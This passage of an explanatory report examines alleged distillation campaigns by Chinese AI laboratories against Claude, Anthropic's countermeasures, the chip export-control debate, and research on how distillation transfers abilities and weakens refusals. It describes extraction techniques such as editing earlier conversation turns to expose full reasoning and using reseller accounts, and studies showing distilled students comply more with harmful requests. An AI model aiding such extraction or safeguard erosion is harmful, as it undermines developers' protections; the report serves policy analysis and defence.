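- It was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.
- It had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.
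- It was developing changes to its products and models that would make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* listed the changes to products and models among the controls already in place, but those changes were still in development in February.

These measures did not stop the distillers, judging by the September figures, though Anthropic may also have become better at finding them. It has since added stronger protections for Claude's reasoning. Customers now see a summary of that reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning in full. Anthropic can also require proof of identity from accounts that appear to be reselling Claude or operating from a country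 where it is not available.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure excludes methods it has not yet noticed and transcripts that resellers collect from users who seem legitimate.

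The defences cost Anthropic revenue and burden some honest customers. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data, and turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. The classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

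许 also described an Anthropic experiment that suggests how much protection the summaries give. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model trained on full reasoning solved 80.4% of them, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. A distiller who gets only summaries therefore loses 8.6 percentage points on this test, much less than the 90 to 99% fall in extracted data might suggest.

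## How did Anthropic connect distillation to chip export controls?

Besides describing its own defences, Anthropic argued in the February statement that the three campaigns gave Washington another reason to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A reader could easily draw the opposite conclusion, since the companies seemed to have found a way round the controls that required no smuggled hardware. Anthropic's argument has five steps:

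1. Chip export controls help to preserve America's lead in AI.
2. Distillation lets Chinese laboratories narrow that lead by another route.
3. Observers who do not know about the distillation see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that innovation has defeated the controls.
4. Distillation on a large scale itself requires advanced chips.
5. The controls therefore limit both the training of Chinese models and the scale of distillation.

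Anthropic supported the link to chips with a single clause, "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". It did not say how many chips this would take or what the companies would use them for.

### The H200 rule and the Blackwell allegation

The US government had loosened the controls less than six weeks earlier. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and larger, faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau would now judge export license applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

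The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 on the bureau's performance scale, more than four times the main threshold of 4,800. The H200 scores about 15,800. An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders and will not exceed half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

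Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from working harder to catch up.

In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November, after $2.4 billion of sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

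On the day Anthropic published its post, a senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, offered another explanation for China's progress. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

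The official added that DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If both allegations are true, DeepSeek was evading the chip controls while copying American models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, took the episode as proof that exporting any AI chips to China is dangerous, because companies that ignore the ban would also ignore licence conditions.

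### Have the controls preserved a lead?

The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

The lead in models is much smaller. Just Security put it at about seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic's estimates suggest the lead has barely recovered since DeepSeek R1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House Select Committee in September 2025 that R1 had temporarily narrowed the lead from 18 months to six (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra said it could have been 12 to 18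 months without distillation.

Nobody can observe how close Chinese companies would be to American ones if they could buy any chip they wanted, so the best evidence comes from the companies themselves. Clark pointed to reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. He was less careful with a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In one answer, Clark wrote that Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power to match American results, which is a claim about how efficiently they use their chips. In another, he wrote that DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage", which sounds like a claim about how many chips it has.

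Even so, the controls have probably had some effect on companies that complain about them and go to such trouble to evade them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. If that's right, the controls could still slow China's progress.

The value of a delay depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to matter strategically. Anthropic expects that to happen by 2028, which would make a lead of a year or two extremely valuable. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, he argued that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes a decade or more, the drawbacks of the controls matter more, because the controls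 give China a reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot control.

Anthropic answers that China was subsidising its chip industry heavily before the controls began and remains far behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cited an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is good evidence about the next two years, but Ding is concerned about what happens after that.

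### Did observers misread China's progress?

After DeepSeek released R1, critics of the export controls inferred that clever engineering had made up for the missing chips. Anthropic objected to that inference, which is weaker if the companies took some of their models' abilities from Claude.

Anthropic's claims about distillation offer a different explanation for America's narrow lead, but someone who judges the export controls by the size of that lead can accept all of them and still be disappointed in the controls. To defend the controls, Anthropic has to show that the lead would be smaller without them, and evidence of distillation doesn't show that.

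In its May paper, Anthropic noted that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. The export controls cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they cannot import. The House Select Committee described one such arrangement, in which a cloud company was installing about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance.

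Companies that go to these lengths still depend on American chips, which supports Anthropic's view that they did not overcome the export controls through innovation. Their efforts also offer a second explanation for Chinese progress, unrelated to Claude.

### How much computing power does distillation need?

Collecting Claude's answers requires almost no computing power from a laboratory, because chips belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners process the prompts. The laboratory's computer only has to send and store text.

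Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At about four characters per token, 400 billion tokens take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Collecting examples of Claude working as an agent also requires machines to run its commands, but standard servers can do this.

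Training on the answers requires AI chips, but not many. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The upper estimate of 400 billion tokens is 2.7% of that, so training a model of V3's size on all of it once would take about 75,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do this in a day and a half, for about $150,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Larger models and repeated passes would cost more, but still only a small part of the total cost of building the model.

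Most of the computing goes into other stages. The laboratory first has to train a base model good enough to learn from Claude's answers. After training the model on those answers, it usually continues with reinforcement learning. In the coat example, the teacher can mark the student's four attempts, but the student has to produce them on the laboratory's own chips. Lambert wrote that generating such attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's output cannot replace them. The laboratory also needs chips to run the finished model for customers.

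Anthropic's claim is therefore right if "extraction" covers everything a laboratory must do to turn Claude's answers into a competitive model, but wrong if it means only getting the answers. In the broader sense, the claim amounts to saying that building a leading model takes advanced chips, with or without distillation.

Anthropic was more careful in the May policy paper. It wrote that Chinese laboratories "still require a minimum threshold of compute to illicitly distill effectively", and that reducing their supply of compute "could" impair distillation. It did not say how much compute they need. By the estimate above, training on Claude's answers takes little, and the stages before and after take much more.

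In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cited Anthropic in *AI Distillation Attacks* for the claim that large-scale distillation needs substantial computing power, and concluded that export controls "can directly constrain attack capacity". The institute made a better case in a follow-up memo with the same title, arguing that chips let distillers use the outputs they obtain.

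### Could copied answers make chips matter less?

Distillation can also substitute for chips. Developers now produce much of their training data with AI models, which takes a lot of computing power. Lambert and his colleagues used millions of chip-hours to generate data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. A laboratory that buys Claude's answers through a proxy service uses Anthropic's chips instead of its own to generate this data. Lambert called distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" and said that getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

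*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS that favours strong action against distillation, made the same point. It observed that because American infrastructure generates the data, distillation "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses". By this reasoning, tighter chip controls make distillation more attractive, whereas Anthropic predicted that they would limit it.

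The February evidence can also be read as an argument against chip controls. If copied answers provide most of the benefit, a company with few chips can stay close behind the leaders, and restricting chips achieves little. Fortune (2026) described export controls as "powerless" against the kind of distillation Anthropic alleged. That is correct for querying Claude, which involves no chip exports.

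The best reply is that copied answers and chips serve different purposes, so a laboratory with plenty of one still needs the other. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. The Information confirmed part of this, citing three people who said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Moonshot needed more of them for K4, K3's larger successor. If Claude's answers had been enough, Moonshot would have had little reason to seek restricted hardware.

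Lambert's conclusion also supports the reply. He did not accept Anthropic's account of why Chinese models are good, because he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' success. He also thought that fully preventing distillation was almost impossible. But he shared Anthropic's view of the chip controls, writing that restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful" than policing access to models.

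This reply would weaken another part of Anthropic's argument, because the more a model's quality depends on a laboratory's own reinforcement learning, the less of China's progress distillation can explain. Lambert made that case in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that copied answers mainly help a laboratory get started in a new area and matter less as developers devote more computing to reinforcement learning. Anthropic needs distillation to be important enough to explain much of the progress that made the controls look ineffective, but not so important that companies can manage without chips. Both can be true, but the February statement contains no measurement of either.

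Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, argued that chips have little to do with the decision to distil. In its view, Chinese laboratories distil mainly because they lack good training data, and losing access to distillation would set them back only temporarily. American developers can buy examples and practice tasks from specialist suppliers, and CNAS also noted that China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped. If data is the main shortage, tighter chip controls would neither increase distillation much nor stop it.

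### Anthropic's case before and after February

Anthropic had been arguing for chip controls since at least January 2025, when Dario Amodei published an essay in response to DeepSeek. Willison, a programmer who summarised the essay at the time, wrote that Amodei saw DeepSeek's V3 model as part of the normal trend towards better and cheaper models. Amodei concluded that the controls should continue.

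In written answers to the House Select Committee in September 2025, Clark noted that DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800s before the October 2023 rules, and attributed its slow progress after R1 to a shortage of chips. He objected to renewed sales of the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at running models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025. He also called for action against smuggling, citing a $390 million scheme in Singapore to send servers to DeepSeek. He did not mention distillation there, although Anthropic had warned about it a few days earlier when it announced its ownership rule.

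Anthropic added distillation to its case for export controls in February 2026, and by May it was giving distillation and chips equal weight. In *2028*, published while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models. It thought that closing both workarounds could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. *2028* called for measures against distillation and tighter controls on chips, remote access to them and the machines that make them. Anthropic also argued that a laboratory with more chips will tend to find more improvements, because discovering better methods takes many experiments, which require computing power. This was its response to the claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive.

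Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute" when the company accused Alibaba in June, Fortune reported.

Over these 18 months, Anthropic attributed Chinese progress first to an ordinary trend, then to early chip purchases, and then to distillation and smuggling, while its recommendation stayed the same. The explanations are compatible and concern different models. But Anthropic took slow progress at DeepSeek as evidence that the controls work and fast progress as evidence that someone was evading them, so few outcomes could count against the controls. If a Chinese laboratory reached the frontier with domestic chips and without copying American models, that should count against the controls.

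### Anthropic's commercial interest

Other critics besides Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, also questioned Anthropic's motives. A commentator in Fortune thought the main concern in the Alibaba dispute was the effect on Anthropic's profitability. Ding doubted that a company that had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books was "the right voice" to complain about copying.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj warned against policies that would favour the commercial interests of AI laboratories over those of the public. He was referring to new property rights in the text that models produce, which would also restrict American competitors. He did not discuss whether Anthropic gains from chip controls.

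Anthropic probably gains from chip export controls. Chinese developers sell access to capable models at low prices, and chip shortages make it harder for them to improve those models or serve more customers. Anthropic also buys enormous amounts of computing power. The House Select Committee argued that every H200 sent to China uses scarce memory and factory capacity that American companies need, so a ban on sales could make computing power easier for Anthropic to get.

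This interest is a good reason to be cautious about claims that only Anthropic can check. One such claim is that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and Anthropic published no measurements to support it. The interest matters much less for claims about how models are trained, because outsiders can test those. Lambert, who has no stake in Claude's sales, also thought that restricting chips would do more than policing access.

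Supporters of chip sales also have financial interests. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells there, and the government was collecting a 25% tariff on the H200s.

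## How much of the Chinese companies' progress came from Claude?

Nobody has published a measurement that would settle how much of the companies' progress came from Claude. Anthropic wrote that the three companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But it had counted requests to Claude, and that count does not show how much the answers improved the companies' models. Its claim also covers other American companies' models, for which it gave no figures.

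Experiments suggest that a stronger model's answers can help a lot in post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. They seem to help much less in pretraining, the earlier and far larger stage in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability depends on those answers.

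### How to measure a teacher's contribution

The most direct way to measure Claude's contribution is to train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and give both the same test. If the first copy solves 60 of 100 programming problems and the second solves 50, Claude's answers added ten points on that test.

The result depends heavily on what the second copy trains on instead. Without Claude, Moonshot could have used another model, hired programmers to write examples or done more reinforcement learning. If one of these substitutes raises the second copy's score to 58, Moonshot loses only two points by not having Claude. Anthropic could cite the ten-point difference to show that distillation matters, while a critic could cite the two-point difference to show that blocking Claude would achieve little.

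Only the companies can run this test on their own models, but outsiders can approximate it with open-weight models. Anthropic came close to doing so when it compared a model trained on Claude's full reasoning with one trained on summaries. Measuring Claude's contribution would also require the score of a model trained on neither.

It is hard to be sure that a model has not learned from another model's output. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes a Microsoft model that was meant to learn reasoning from scratch. The developer doubts that Microsoft removed every example of model-written reasoning from the training text, because the internet is now full of them.

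Outsiders can more easily look for traces of a particular teacher model in another model's outputs, which may show that the developer used that teacher. They can also test the model on tasks unlike those in the teacher's data. If it has improved only on familiar tasks, it has learned less than its benchmark scores suggest.

### How much text the campaigns produced

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so estimating the number of tokens requires assuming an average length. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange, or roughly 1,500 English words, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 0.3 billion tokens. Lambert used a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects, which gives much higher totals.

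| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130 to 325 billion |

All these amounts are tiny compared with pretraining data. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot's 6.8 billion tokens from Claude are 0.04% of that, and even 85 billion would be about 0.5%. DeepSeek's 0.3 billion are 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used for V3.

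Post-training uses far less data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, estimated that the 800,000 R1 samples DeepSeek used to train its smaller models came to about 4 billion tokens. Lambert and his colleagues trained Olmo 3 to imitate about 20 billion tokens of examples. If each exchange with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek got less than a tenth as much text as the R1 set contained, Moonshot got more than the R1 set, and MiniMax got more than Olmo 3's developers used. Lambert expected DeepSeek's requests to have a negligible effect on its next large model, but thought the other two companies had collected enough to "meaningfully improve" post-training.

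The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how useful they were, though. An agent may call the model 50 times while working on one software problem. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 attempts at a task, with much repetition within each. When DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, the useful part of the reply may have been a single number. A small set of examples can also be valuable. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), summarising earlier research, described distillation of reasoning as surprisingly data-efficient, although student models can fail to learn from examples that are too complex for them.

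The teacher model also has to suit the student model. Lambert noted that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. He added in his later post that open projects had struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often worked better. MiniMax may therefore have gained less from Claude than the size of its campaign implies.

### What distillation transfers in experiments

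*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with and without reasoning from commercial models. After training only on questions and their answers, it solved 3.4% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on reasoning from a Gemini, Claude or GPT model, it solved 52 to 55%. On MATH, a harder set, training on this reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

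The GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks. Meta also publishes a post-trained version of this model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version scored 77% on GSM8K before any further training. The two groups may have run the test differently, but the commercial teachers seem to have supplied basic post-training that the student lacked. Moonshot and DeepSeek can do that post-training themselves.

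Rawat and colleagues started with more capable student models and saw smaller gains. They trained four small models on answers from three larger open-weight models, using two sets of questions and about 1,000 answers per training run. Only 19 of the 24 resulting models improved on both mathematics tests. In one of the best results, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 39.8% to 53.4% on the harder test and from 75.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K.

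How much a student keeps depends on its size and on the test. Epoch AI compared R1 with the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's samples:

| Model | MATH | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

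The seven-billion-parameter student scored close to R1 on MATH but more than 22 points below it on GPQA, so the MATH result alone would overstate how much it had caught up.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that pretraining with a teacher brought only small gains. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, had an average accuracy on later tests 0.3% to 3.4% higher than the same model trained without a teacher. The largest teacher, with eight billion parameters, helped slightly less than a teacher half its size. All the teachers were much weaker than Claude, so the experiment does not rule out a bigger benefit from a leading model.

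Evidence is mixed on whether imitating a teacher's reasoning helps a model with unfamiliar tasks. *EKLAV* (2026) trained models to pick out the most relevant tables. A student model that imitated the teacher's full reasoning beat one trained only on answers in every test that resembled the training data, but the answer-only student won three of the four tests that did not. *EKLAV* also cited studies in which models that imitated written-out reasoning did almost perfectly on familiar problems but failed when the task or format changed moderately.

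*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) found better transfer. On new problems, distilled models still produced reasoning steps that came from their teacher, and these steps tended to appear in correct answers. This correlation doesn't show that the steps made the answers correct, since a model may revert to its behavior from before distillation when a problem is too hard for it. But the distilled models had evidently learned more than the answers to particular questions.

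Most of these student models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The best evidence for large models comes from several studies, cited in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which distillation gave larger models a better start for later reinforcement learning.

### Can researchers find Claude inside a Chinese model?

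Lambert said the Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because they were trained on text that Claude had written. Rawat and colleagues developed a more systematic test, which measures how much more probability a model assigns to each suspected teacher's answers than an earlier version of the model did.

The method uses a score called the loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a text. Suppose the loss on Claude's answers falls from 1.3 in the earlier version to 0.9 in the later one, while the loss on R1's answers falls from 1.4 to 1.2. The drop is 0.4 for Claude's answers and 0.2 for R1's, so Claude is the more likely teacher. The comparison with the earlier version matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

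The method identified the right teacher for all 19 of the researchers' own student models and all seven public models they tested that had learned from R1. But it needs the teacher's full reasoning, and it never identified R1 when the researchers used only R1's final answers. Anthropic hides most of Claude's reasoning, so outsiders would struggle to use this method to tell whether Kimi or MiniMax's models learned from Claude.

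Rawat and colleagues applied the test to R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of a list of possible teachers that included three Claude models. R1 also handled unusual characters in a way typical of models trained on o1's text. The researchers called these results preliminary because real models may have several teachers that also learned from one another. OpenAI, which had already accused DeepSeek of distillation, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

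Even a reliable trace would not show how much the teacher contributed. In one of the researchers' experiments, 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher, far too few to explain a model's abilities. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a different kind of fingerprint on students that had each learned from 1,000 examples. When 50 of the examples were school mathematics problems, the fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 answers to such problems. With 800, sixteen times as many, it appeared in 93, less than twice as often. The fingerprint never appeared in answers to general questions, so a search in the wrong subject would have missed the teacher.

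### What the companies disclose

Moonshot's reports describe a lot of work that Claude could not have done. For Kimi K2, the company developed a new method of adjusting the model's parameters and used it throughout pretraining without the sudden instabilities that can ruin a long run. It then generated large amounts of data on agent tasks and applied reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Claude could have helped generate the data, and Moonshot's summary of that work does not name the models it used.

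Moonshot allegedly collected Claude's answers on agent tasks and computer vision, among other subjects. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published three weeks before the February statement, Moonshot credited its progress in vision partly to mixing a small share of images into pretraining from early on. Both accounts could be true, since Moonshot could have used Claude's answers later, in post-training.

For Kimi K3, Moonshot distilled its own models. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, notes on the company's technical report, Moonshot first trained the model to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists for different subjects and levels of effort. It combined them by training a single model on its own attempts, with guidance from the specialists. If Moonshot used Claude's answers, they were most likely among the initial examples.

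A developer can also get such examples from Chinese models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that is separate from Moonshot's, despite the name. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, and the developers generated their example data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This shows that a substitute for Claude exists in 2026, though one may not have existed when the three companies began their campaigns. The examples from DeepSeek and Kimi may also carry over some of what those models learned from Claude.

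### The dispute over how much it matters

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave distillation the largest role. Their joint advisory of September 2026 called it "the critical core" of the companies' model development. The Chinese Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory. The agencies based their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data. They did not report comparing models trained with and without that data.

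The advisory's chronology is also doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave.

An article in Just Security also argued that the effect was large, saying that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". It quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Few people who think the effect was small would deny that. The article conceded that outsiders cannot easily measure how much any distillation campaign improved a model.

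Anthropic's nearest approach to a number is Tarun Chhabra's estimate, which implies that distillation halved America's lead.

Benchmark scores cannot show how much of the progress came from Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by SCSP, a Washington think tank that is worried about distillation, tracked the gap between US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about nine by November 2025. The US agencies date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025 and MiniMax's from late 2025, so neither explains the biggest gain. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5. That narrowing coincided with much larger campaigns, but SCSP warned that the scores cannot separate the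 effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to estimate the benefit. It noted that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asked whether distillation could make up for the gap. Distilling from R1 appeared to reduce the pretraining computation needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH, too wide a range to support a general figure. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training data. Epoch tentatively guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. Getting the same result with a third of the computing would be a large gain, so this estimate is closer to Anthropic's view than to that of its sharpest critics.

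Those critics think that most of the progress comes from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argued that distilled data gives a model a useful start, but that the large gains come from practising on problems with checkable answers. Training on another model's attempts can even be harmful at that stage, because they differ from the attempts the model would make itself. The Zyphra developer also compared distillation with the American practice of paying experts to write out solutions, which produces similar training material at a much higher price. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the developer has some interest in defending the practice.

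DeepSeek's own experiments support both sides. Its 32-billion-parameter model gained far more from R1's samples than from reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek also turned a much larger base model into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, though the Zyphra developer says the process was less efficient and the result was rougher. The flagship models of all three companies are much closer in size to that larger model, so they probably need a teacher less than small models do, although a teacher could still save the companies time.

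Lambert's position is similar. He said distilled examples could still give a company its start in a field such as advanced physics. He thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to help Kimi K3. As a Moonshot employee pointed out in Shen's report, the company launched K3 two weeks after Fable's public release.

Interconnected said its data-shortage explanation applied mainly to independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because large technology groups can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since attributed the largest of the distillation campaigns against Claude to Alibaba, which is one of those groups, so the distinction now looks weaker.

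Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese companies a boost, but that public information does not show how big it is. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that several other factors, including the ability of Chinese engineers, were at least as important.

Sokhansanj argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before adopting strong measures against it. He pointed out that DeepSeek was among China's best developers although Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. This was a reasonable point in July, but it depended on Anthropic having seen most of DeepSeek's activity. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was about 80 times as high, and its counts never included requests to OpenAI's or Google's models.

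The uncertainty he identified remains. He suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether developers could get the same help from existing open-weight models.

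## Why did Anthropic call distillation a national security risk?

Anthropic wrote that distillation is a national security risk because illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using American models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It warned that foreign laboratories could build the copied abilities, without those safeguards, into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It also argued that releasing the distilled models openly would multiply the risk by letting the abilities spread "freely beyond any single government's control".

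The claims about criminal and military use need different evidence, because an army that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it to stop refusing. Good safeguards may therefore hinder criminals without keeping the model out of military use. Anthropic published no safety tests of the three companies' models in February, but governments and outside researchers have tested several of them.

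### Why a student may not learn to refuse

A model refuses dangerous requests mainly because its developer trained it to. A company that sells access to a model can also run separate programs that block requests or answers. Someone who asks Claude millions of programming questions will get few refusals and probably discard them as useless for training. Training on Claude's text cannot reproduce the separate blocking programs.

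Further training can also weaken refusals that the student has already learned, even if the new examples are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with and without a larger model from the same family as teacher. The table shows how often each student then complied with harmful requests, on the test where distillation did that student the most damage.

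| Student | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation did much more damage than ordinary training to Llama but slightly less to the other two models, so much of the problem seems to come from further training of any kind. Formatting also mattered, since the distilled Gemma model complied with only 19.2% of the requests when the researchers left out the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The researchers trained the distilled models on their teachers' full probabilities, so training on text alone may be closer to what the Chinese companies did.

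Some of a teacher's caution may carry over anyway. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of an Alibaba model, one more willing to risk harming people for a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and general knowledge questions, and the researchers trained smaller student models on the correct answers from each. The training text contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then gave the students business decisions in which one option advanced the goal but put people at risk. One student avoided the harm in 59% of cases when trained on the more cautious version's answers and in 31% when trained on the other's.

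The effect was weaker with teachers from another model family. The students' refusals of harmful requests followed no consistent pattern, but that part of the experiment was a poor test because the two teachers refused such requests at almost the same rate.

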